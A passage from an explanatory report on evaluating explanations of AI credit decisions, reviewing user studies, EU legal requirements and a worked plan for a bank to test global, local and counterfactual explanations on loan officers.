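Fernández-Loría instead defines an explanation as a set of inputs that together change the decision, with none that could be left out. With the average applicant as the reference, income alone is such a set for A, and so is tenure alone. For B, the sets are income alone and debt alone. These sets directly answer the question about the decision, but they don't show how close either applicant came to approval. The attributions are still useful to a developer who wants to know how the model builds up its scores.

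### What people say they need

An explanation that suits one task may not suit another. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with financial investments to rate 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5. The experts rated them for six uses of explanations and the workers for five. The table shows six of the qualities and three of the uses, with the two groups' ratings combined.

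| Quality of the explanation | Deciding with AI advice | Assessing what an AI can do | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| Helps people decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| Short | 3.09 | 3.58 | 2.84 |

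Completeness varies most in importance between uses. People thought it mattered far more for auditing than for deciding a case, which supports giving the auditor a global explanation and the loan officer something narrower. Liao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which decision-makers were less interested in global explanations when short of time.

The survey collected opinions about what would help, which the experiments on ratings give reason to doubt. It also left out people who want to contest a decision. The participants were online workers who imagined using an investment tool, so the results are weak evidence of what A needs after a refusal.

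### How much people know about the task

The best explanation may also depend on how well its readers know the subject. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested this with two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task than the second.

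Participants each judged 32 cases. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups each saw one of four kinds: feature importance for the model as a whole, feature contribution to the current prediction, similar cases with known outcomes, or counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these aims. In the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them than the other kinds did, and counterfactuals didn't seem to help people trust the model to the right degree. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that the later journal version of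 Wang and Yin's study found the same advantage for feature contribution with both simple and complex models, provided people knew something about the task.

This pattern fits Chen and colleagues' theory that people need some knowledge of a task before an explanation can help them judge an answer. It doesn't prove the theory, because predicting crime and predicting trees differ in many other ways. People who say they know something about reoffending may also have strong opinions about it rather than knowledge.

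Feature contribution, a local explanation, did better than feature importance, a global one. But feature importance ranks features for the whole model, so the ranking was the same in all 32 cases and could hardly help anyone tell which predictions were certain and which were doubtful. The measure in Dodge and colleagues' experiment also favoured local explanations, because people had to recognise which individual predictions depended on race. Global explanations would have the advantage if people had to identify which groups the model refuses most often.

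### "Because" or "if"

A bank can give A the same reason in two ways. A causal explanation is "We refused you because you have been in your job for one year." A counterfactual one is "If you had been in your job for three years, we would have approved you." Experiments that measured understanding and satisfaction separately gave mixed results on whether counterfactuals are more useful.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne had 127 people learn to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People shown counterfactuals predicted the decisions more accurately than people shown only descriptions, but barely more accurately than people shown causal explanations. Participants were still more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted them more.

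Celar and Byrne compared the same two forms in 2023, using decisions about drinking and driving and about chemical safety. People rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but didn't predict the AI's decisions any better with them. When people had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. An evaluator who used only forward simulation would have missed this advantage.

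Counterfactuals also give more information than causal explanations. Warren and colleagues point out that a counterfactual supplies another value of the feature, whereas a causal explanation repeats one that people have already seen. "If you had been in your job for three years" gives A a second applicant with a known result. To test whether the "if" itself helps, researchers could compare the counterfactual with a causal sentence that contains the same fact, such as "because you have been in your job for less than three years".

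Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, found that counterfactual explanations and factual ones, which describe the case as it is, improved different aspects of people's predictions of reoffending. Neither type made the predictions more accurate, fairer and more reliable all at once.

### Six versions of a loan decision

Cau and Spano compared explanations in a task much like the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most of whom had little experience with loans, to accept or reject applications described by 11 attributes. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar applicants, Shapley values, a rule from the Anchor method, or three counterfactual applicants. Everyone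 decided eight practice cases with feedback, then eight cases without feedback.

The researchers expected people to be most accurate with Shapley values. Because they were running several tests, they decided in advance to count only p-values below .01 as significant. Neither Shapley values (p = .0349) nor counterfactuals (p = .0149) met this threshold, but the researchers still wrote in the abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy.

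A follow-up analysis, which Cau and Spano had not planned, suggests something more specific. It estimated the effect of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect was +0.87 (p = .0015), with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI's prediction was correct (p = .0133). If the analysis used wrong predictions as its baseline, which is the usual way to code them, then

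effect when the AI is wrong = 0.87

effect when the AI is right = 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03

Converted back into odds, the results show that counterfactuals multiplied people's odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. This suggests that counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice. The abstract instead emphasises that counterfactuals made people rely more on the AI when it was right. Since the analysis was unplanned, the result needs to be tested in a new experiment before a bank bases a decision on it.

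People rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the Shapley values (p = .0152). A bank that chose by these ratings would have dropped the counterfactuals, even though they may have protected its officers best.

High stated confidence also multiplied the odds that people followed the AI by about 3.4. This could be dangerous, because the display gave the AI's accuracy as 83%, but the AI was right in only five of the eight cases. Before adding any explanation, the bank should check that the model is right about nine times in ten when its stated confidence is 90%.

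### A small study of interactive explanations

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports that people trusted an AI system most when it gave interactive explanations, which let them ask questions such as what would happen if an applicant earned more. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones.

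However, only 15 people took part, and each saw only one of the four versions, so about four people saw each. The paper claims that this was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but that would normally take well over a hundred people. It is also inconsistent about the number of loan cases (five or 15) and the number of points on the trust scale (five or seven).

The larger problem is that Sunny measured trust only by asking people. The study included a good AI that was about 90% accurate and a bad one that was about 65% accurate. Participants were more accepting of the bad AI when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. Sunny treats this as a sign that people value a transparent process, but it could equally mean that the explanations persuaded people to accept a system that was wrong about a third of the time. Cheng and colleagues' study of 199 participants is better evidence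 for using interactive explanations, because it found that they improved understanding but not trust.

### Why a winner in one study may lose in the next

Counterfactuals satisfied people in the study by Warren and colleagues but confused them in the one by Cau and Spano. Warren and colleagues used a sentence about a changed feature, while Cau and Spano showed three alternative applicants with 11 attributes each. Both displays count as counterfactual because the term describes what an explanation contains, not how much of it people have to read at once.

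The studies also gave people different tasks. In some, people predicted the AI's decisions, while in others they made their own. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations both ways and found that results from the artificial prediction task did not predict results from real decision-making. People's ratings during the decision task didn't predict how well they did at it either.

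A bank can still use published experiments to narrow its options. It should look for studies whose participants had the same question as its own users, knew about as much and saw a similar display, and then test the two or three most promising explanations itself.

### What European law asks for

The law may limit the choice. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

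The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. It has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

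This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require counterfactuals or hold that one is always enough. A would learn very little about the procedure from "Three years in the job would have been enough", but much more from several such changes together with the data the bank used. The word "actually" also excludes the false letter about credit history, however clear and concise that letter is.

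Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An authority may therefore see the bank's full formula even if A does not.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, but it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. None of the explanations in the experiments above would then be enough, because A would also need to know whether the officer followed the model or made an independent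 judgment.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The new date for systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether applicants must wait until then to use Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties. A bank could argue that the right has no effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. It is safer to prepare these explanations now, especially as the GDPR right is already in force.

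### Choosing for the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

The table draws on the experiments, the legal requirements and the ways people misread each kind of explanation. Its recommendations are starting points for testing, because no experiment has compared all these options on the same loan model.

| Person and purpose | Start with | Add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant checking for a mistake | Local: the data used and what counted against them | A counterfactual for each doubtful fact | Treating their own case as the general rule |
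| Applicant planning to reapply | Several counterfactuals | The part of the global rule that limits the advice | Following advice that fails when something else changes |
| Loan officer deciding a case | Local: facts that the officer can check | A counterfactual and a tested confidence score | Accepting more bad advice |
| Loan officer learning the model | Global: the rule in short form | Practice cases with feedback | Overlooking unusual cases |
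| Auditor looking for unequal treatment | Global: the rule and approval rates by group | Counterfactuals for many applicants | Missing a gap that a surrogate or an average hides |

The applicant's letter should combine all three kinds, because A may want both to check the refusal and to plan for another application. The bank could write:

> Your application scored 32, and we approve scores of 40 or more. We used an income of 42 thousand, a debt of 15 thousand and one year in your job. With no other changes, we would have approved your application if you had an income of 50 thousand, a debt of 7 thousand or three years in the job. Each of the first four years in a job adds five points. A new job sets the count back to zero.

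The second sentence lets applicant A spot a wrong figure, the third gives A a choice, and the last two prevent the most likely mistakes, such as taking a better-paid job and losing the points for tenure. The bank should also state how long it will honour these figures, since it may retrain the model. A can still read the letter in half a minute, but if the model had 30 features, the bank would have to choose which details to include and test which ones applicants could use.

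The loan officer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept the refusal. A counterfactual can show which facts are worth checking, because an error of two years in A's tenure, or of 8 thousand in A's income or debt, could change the recommendation. The officer can start with whichever of these is most often wrong in the bank's files. The global rule is better suited to training, when the officer has time to practise with it. The bank should still flag unusual applications during real work, because in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments a clear formula distracted people from the odd apartment.

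The auditor needs the global rule and the approval rates, but can also learn from counterfactuals collected across applicants. In the care-work example, one more year in the job would have raised the score of all 80 refused applicants from 35 to 40. In a single letter, this looks like one person's bad luck, but counting the counterfactuals by group shows that 60% of the people returning from care work were refused because they were one year short, compared with 20% of everyone else. The auditor can then ask the bank for evidence that a second year in the job makes people more likely to repay.

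## Running one evaluation when the measures disagree

Suppose the bank has drafted a global, a local and a counterfactual explanation for training its loan officers and wants to keep one of them. Each may win on a different measure, and anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can make almost any design win. The bank therefore has to decide what will count before it collects data:

1. Name the audience and what they will use the explanation for.
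2. Choose the one measure that will decide between the designs.
3. Set minimum levels for the other measures.
4. Choose the comparison groups.
5. Run a small pilot.
6. Preregister the plan, which means posting a dated copy that nobody can change later.
7. Test the designs.
8. Report every measure, including those on which the chosen design lost.

### From a purpose to a deciding measure

The officers need to know how the model behaves so that they can tell applicants what to expect and notice if that changes. This makes forward simulation a sensible deciding measure. But a high score wouldn't make up for bad lending, so the bank also sets minimum requirements. Officers with the explanation must not accept more wrong advice, or less right advice, than officers without it. They must also rate their own understanding at 4 out of 7 or higher, because otherwise they may stop reading the explanation.

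Another purpose would need other measures. In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design reusable experiments on explanations. In the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly write that reliance and the joint performance of people and AI are not relevant to audits. An auditor needs to understand the system, from explanations that are faithful and cover many cases. The seminar's list of measures for audits also includes the auditor's trust in the system, which is an odd choice, since an audit that uncovers a fault should lower trust.

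The bank can't look up its minimum levels anywhere. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) found no threshold values for acceptable quality, so researchers can show that one method does better than another but not that either is good enough. The bank can defend using the results of officers who get no explanation as a minimum, because an explanation shouldn't leave people worse off than having none.

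### Checks before recruiting anyone

The bank can rule out poor designs before testing them on people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier work.

| Property | What to check |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
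| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the model gave this output and not another? |
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it mentions? |
| Compactness | Is it short? |
| Composition | Is its format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it give an accurate measure of certainty? |
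| Context | Does it suit the reader's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? |
| Controllability | Can the reader correct it or interact with it? |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility. More of a property isn't always better. The letter about credit history is compact and coherent but false, and a faithful local explanation of the loan model has to break continuity at the fourth year in the job. The list of twelve properties is most useful for finding checks that the bank has forgotten, but none of the properties shows whether a reader can predict what the model will do.

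Researchers seldom test that. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve AI and data science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 22% included a study with people, and 23% of those studies used experts in the subject, or about one paper in 20 overall. More papers took measurements over the years, but the share that included a study with people stayed at around 20%. Among the papers that took measurements without users, 73 covered only one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

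These conferences don't include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where tests on people are probably more common. Researchers still use the list. *EXCODER* (2026), which presents a way to explain time series classification, measures several of the properties. However, it assesses coherence by how much different explanation methods agree, which is a weak test.

### Why the study needs real decisions

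Forward simulation can mislead an evaluator who cares about decisions. Buçinca and colleagues showed this by testing the same two types of explanation on a forward simulation task and a decision task. Online workers in the US saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each plate's nutrients, and was correct for 75% of the plates. Its explanation was four examples of similar plates for half the plates, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

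In the prediction task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and explanations.

| Result | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: trust (of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
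| Decision task: trust (of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the examples in the prediction task and the ingredients in the decision task. Prediction scores were identical for the two designs, even though the examples helped people catch far more of the AI's mistakes in the decision task (p = .01). People in the decision task therefore preferred the worse design. Overall accuracy was also nearly the same. The AI was right on about three plates in four, so the figures above give 74% for examples and 73% for ingredients.

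Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it to save effort. They didn't test this directly, but they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Their finding that explanations improved accuracy is less secure. People with explanations were right on 74% of plates, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice (p = .02). But only 19 people saw the advice alone, and the test treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although each person gave 24 of them. People with explanations also did no better than they would have by always following the AI.

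The bank should therefore use real past applications to measure how often officers accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The simulation test can come afterwards, because taking it first could lead officers to study the explanations more closely than they would at work.

### Comparison groups, pilot and preregistration

The bank needs five groups: one for each design, one with no explanation, and one with an empty explanation that is worded like a reason but gives none. Each officer should see only one version, because what they learn about the model from one design would help them with the next.

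The Dagstuhl report outlines a similar study of nurses who must choose which patient gets an intensive care bed. The nurses choose alone, see an AI's ranking, and choose again. One group sees only the ranking, and two others also see different explanations. The AI is right in 80% of cases, because the researchers worry that more mistakes would bias nurses against it. They would report the results for right and wrong rankings separately. With 20 cases, each nurse would see only four wrong rankings, too few to show much about how that nurse handles bad advice. The bank can use more wrong outputs, as long as it reports how many.

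A pilot with 10 or 20 people can reveal confusing instructions, a test that is too easy or too hard, and how much people's scores vary, but it shouldn't be used to choose between explanations. Asking participants to think aloud is a good way to find unclear wording, but it may change how they behave. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

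The preregistration should state the deciding measure, the minimum levels, the number of people, the reasons for excluding anyone and the planned analysis. The bank can still explore the data afterwards, but it has to label any findings from this as unplanned.

### How many people to test

To compare two groups of equal size, the bank needs roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

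SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, and the difference is the smallest one the bank wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

Suppose the pilot gives a standard deviation of 0.173 for accuracy. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the bank needs

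2 × 7.84 × 0.0299 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 47 people per group.

Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 188 people per group, compared with about 47 for a difference of 10 points, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. Five groups would therefore take 940 people to detect the smaller difference and 235 to detect the larger one. Few banks could spare 940 officers for this, and a bank that tests 235 may miss a useful difference of 5 points.

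The sample size needed depends heavily on the standard deviation, which ranged from 0.125 to 0.237 in the four groups that Baer and colleagues tested. At 0.237, detecting a 10-point difference would take 89 people per group. A small pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat larger value than the pilot gives.

Comparing three designs with one another also involves three comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the number of people needed from 47 and 188 to 63 and 251. Asking each person more questions makes their score less subject to chance, but it can't replace recruiting more people, because people differ in how much they learn.

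### One study with three winners

Suppose the bank finds enough partners to test 188 officers in each group. The results are invented.

| Explanation | Outputs predicted | Perceived understanding (of 7) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 4.1 | 70% | 40% |
| Empty | 60% | 5.0 | 75% | 46% |
| Global | 74% | 4.4 | 72% | 35% |
| Local | 64% | 5.6 | 81% | 52% |
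| Counterfactual | 66% | 5.8 | 74% | 44% |

The global explanation did best on simulation and on resistance to wrong advice, and the counterfactual did best on perceived understanding. If the bank only wants officers to follow the model, the local explanation is best, since officers given it accepted more of the model's advice, both right and wrong.

The counterfactual raised perceived understanding by 1.7 points, but the empty explanation raised it by 0.9. With 188 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in prediction scores is about 3.5 percentage points. The local explanation's 3-point gain over no explanation could therefore be due to chance, but the global explanation's 8-point lead over the counterfactual is very unlikely to be.

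Under the bank's plan, the global explanation leads on the deciding measure, and the bank then checks it against the minimum levels. Chance matters here too, so the plan should state how sure the bank needs to be. Suppose it tolerates a rise of at most 5 points in the acceptance of wrong advice and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below that limit. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the intervals are as follows:

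| Explanation | Change in wrong advice accepted | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | −5 points | −10.1 to +0.1 | Passes |
| Local | +12 points | +6.9 to +17.1 | Fails |
| Counterfactual | +4 points | −1.1 to +9.1 | Fails |

The study can't rule out a rise of 9 points with the counterfactual, though it hasn't shown that the counterfactual does harm. This rule requires proof that a design is safe, which suits a bank that could lose money on every bad loan. The bank chooses the global explanation, which also passes the other two checks. Its rating of 4.4 is above 4, and it is unlikely to reduce acceptance of right advice by more than 5 points.

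If the bank had required a rating of at least 5, no design would have passed. In that case, the bank should rewrite the global explanation, perhaps by adding a worked case, and test it again on new people. It should not lower the requirement, because it would then be choosing the standard to fit the results.

### Weighted totals or minimum levels

The bank could instead add the measures up. To put three of them on a scale from 0 to 100, it can use the percentage of outputs predicted correctly, the ratings rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100, and the percentage of wrong advice that officers rejected.

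| Way of adding up | Global | Local | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65.2 | 62.9 | 67.3 |
| Equal weights, with predictions corrected for guessing | 56.6 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| 50% predictions, 20% ratings, 30% wrong advice rejected | 67.8 | 61.7 | 65.8 |

With equal weights, the counterfactual explanation has the highest total. Correcting the prediction scores for the 50% that guessing would give puts the global explanation ahead, although the data and weights are the same. A total also lets an explanation's high ratings offset the harm it does. The counterfactual explanation leads in the first row because of its high ratings, although officers who saw it accepted more wrong advice than officers who saw no explanation.

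Totals have two advantages. The bank has to state how much each measure is worth, and it doesn't reject a design for narrowly missing a limit. Totals work best when the measures share a unit, such as money, which the bank can use if it knows what a bad loan and an hour of training cost. Otherwise, it is better to set minimum levels for possible harms and use the deciding measure to choose among the designs that pass.

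Researchers face the same problem when they rank systems on public leaderboards. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a leaderboard for systems that use Wikipedia to answer questions and select sentences to support each answer. Its score measures how well the answer and the sentences match those that human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate ten of these systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system.

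Most correlations between the automatic scores and people's ratings or completion times were below 0.5. Among the real systems, one ranked fourth by the leaderboard's score, third by usability ratings and last by a score for how closely its answers and sentences were connected. The annotators' answers and sentences came first on every automatic ranking but in the lower half on usability.

Schuff and colleagues also found that the leaderboard's score agreed less with people's ratings for systems submitted later. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people target it. Their explanation is plausible, but with only ten real systems the trend could have other causes. The ratings also don't test understanding, so a weak correlation with them doesn't prove the automatic scores are useless.

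They rank systems in groups called Pareto fronts instead of giving each system a single score. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the bank's study, the counterfactual beats the local explanation on predictions, ratings and wrong advice, so the bank could drop the local one without choosing any weights. But the local explanation leads on acceptance of right advice, so counting that as a fourth measure would return it to the first front.

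Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that using many measures can put nearly every system on the same Pareto front. When they ranked the 15 systems by human measures, eight were on the first front, including an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded it.

### Why results are hard to combine across studies

Averaging published studies would be a poor substitute for the bank's own study, because they rarely measure the same thing. Ma found that researchers with similar goals use different methods to evaluate explanations. At Dagstuhl, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, many with overlapping names. The 21 comparative studies that Sperrle and colleagues reviewed had between 20 and 1,994 participants,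 with a median of 160, and didn't always report participants' age, gender or background.

Grouping studies by what they measure doesn't resolve all their disagreements. A review by Rong and colleagues, summarised in *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), sorted user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or collaboration between people and AI. Even among the studies of objective understanding, results conflicted on whether people do better with a model they can read than with a black box.

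Nava Tintarev pointed out at Dagstuhl that researchers seldom repeat studies of explanations to check whether the results hold. She described a series of replications on programs that recommend something to a group, such as a restaurant for friends with different tastes, and so need a rule for combining people's preferences. In one of the studies, the rule affected how fair and satisfying people found the recommendation, but the researchers were surprised to find that the amount of explanation made no detectable difference.

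Tintarev listed design choices that matter in replications, including the baseline, whether each person sees one version or several, and how complex the task is. A replication that changes any of these may get a different result even if the original was sound. The bank should therefore publish its cases, instructions and explanations along with its results.

*With friends like these, who needs explanations* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same series, found that the rule for combining preferences affected both objective and perceived understanding. Its follow-up analysis suggests looking at each kind of task separately instead of computing one overall score. In the bank's study, officers might predict nearly every output correctly except for applicants like B, who have already passed the four-year limit. An average of 74% would hide this gap, which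 the bank could close by adding one sentence to the explanation.

### Common failures and their signs

The bank can use the data to detect many faults in a study if it has kept each person's answers and included the comparison groups.

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The explanation gives away the output | Prediction scores are almost perfect, but fall to the level of the no-explanation group when the explanation is hidden |
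| Officers predict from their knowledge of lending | The no-explanation group does well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong |
| The explanation only persuades | Acceptance of right and wrong advice rises by about the same amount |
| The explanation only puts people off | Acceptance of right and wrong advice falls by about the same amount |
| People are rating the form of the explanation | The empty explanation gets nearly the same ratings |
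| The test is too easy or too hard | All groups score close to 100% or close to chance |
| People aren't reading | Answers take a few seconds, or one person gives the same answer throughout |
| Only some people learn | Scores form two clusters with few people near the average |
| One design drives people away | More people drop out of one group than of the others |
| The study is too small | The confidence interval includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss |
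| The analysis counts answers as people | The test reports thousands of observations from a few dozen participants |
| Someone chose the measure afterwards | The main result in the report isn't the one in the preregistration |

Uneven dropout is easy to overlook. If a third of the officers shown the global explanation drop out and the most patient ones stay, that group's average may rise even though nobody learned more from the explanation. The bank should report how many people started and finished in each group, and repeat the analysis with everyone who started.

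Some faults appear only after the study. If the bank begins to reward branches for high simulation scores, officers may memorise the 20 test cases. Their scores will then rise without any better understanding of the model, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Schuff and colleagues advise regularly checking automatic scores against people, and the bank can check its own test in a similar way by adding new applications each year. If officers do much better on the old cases than on equally difficult new ones, memorisation has inflated their scores.
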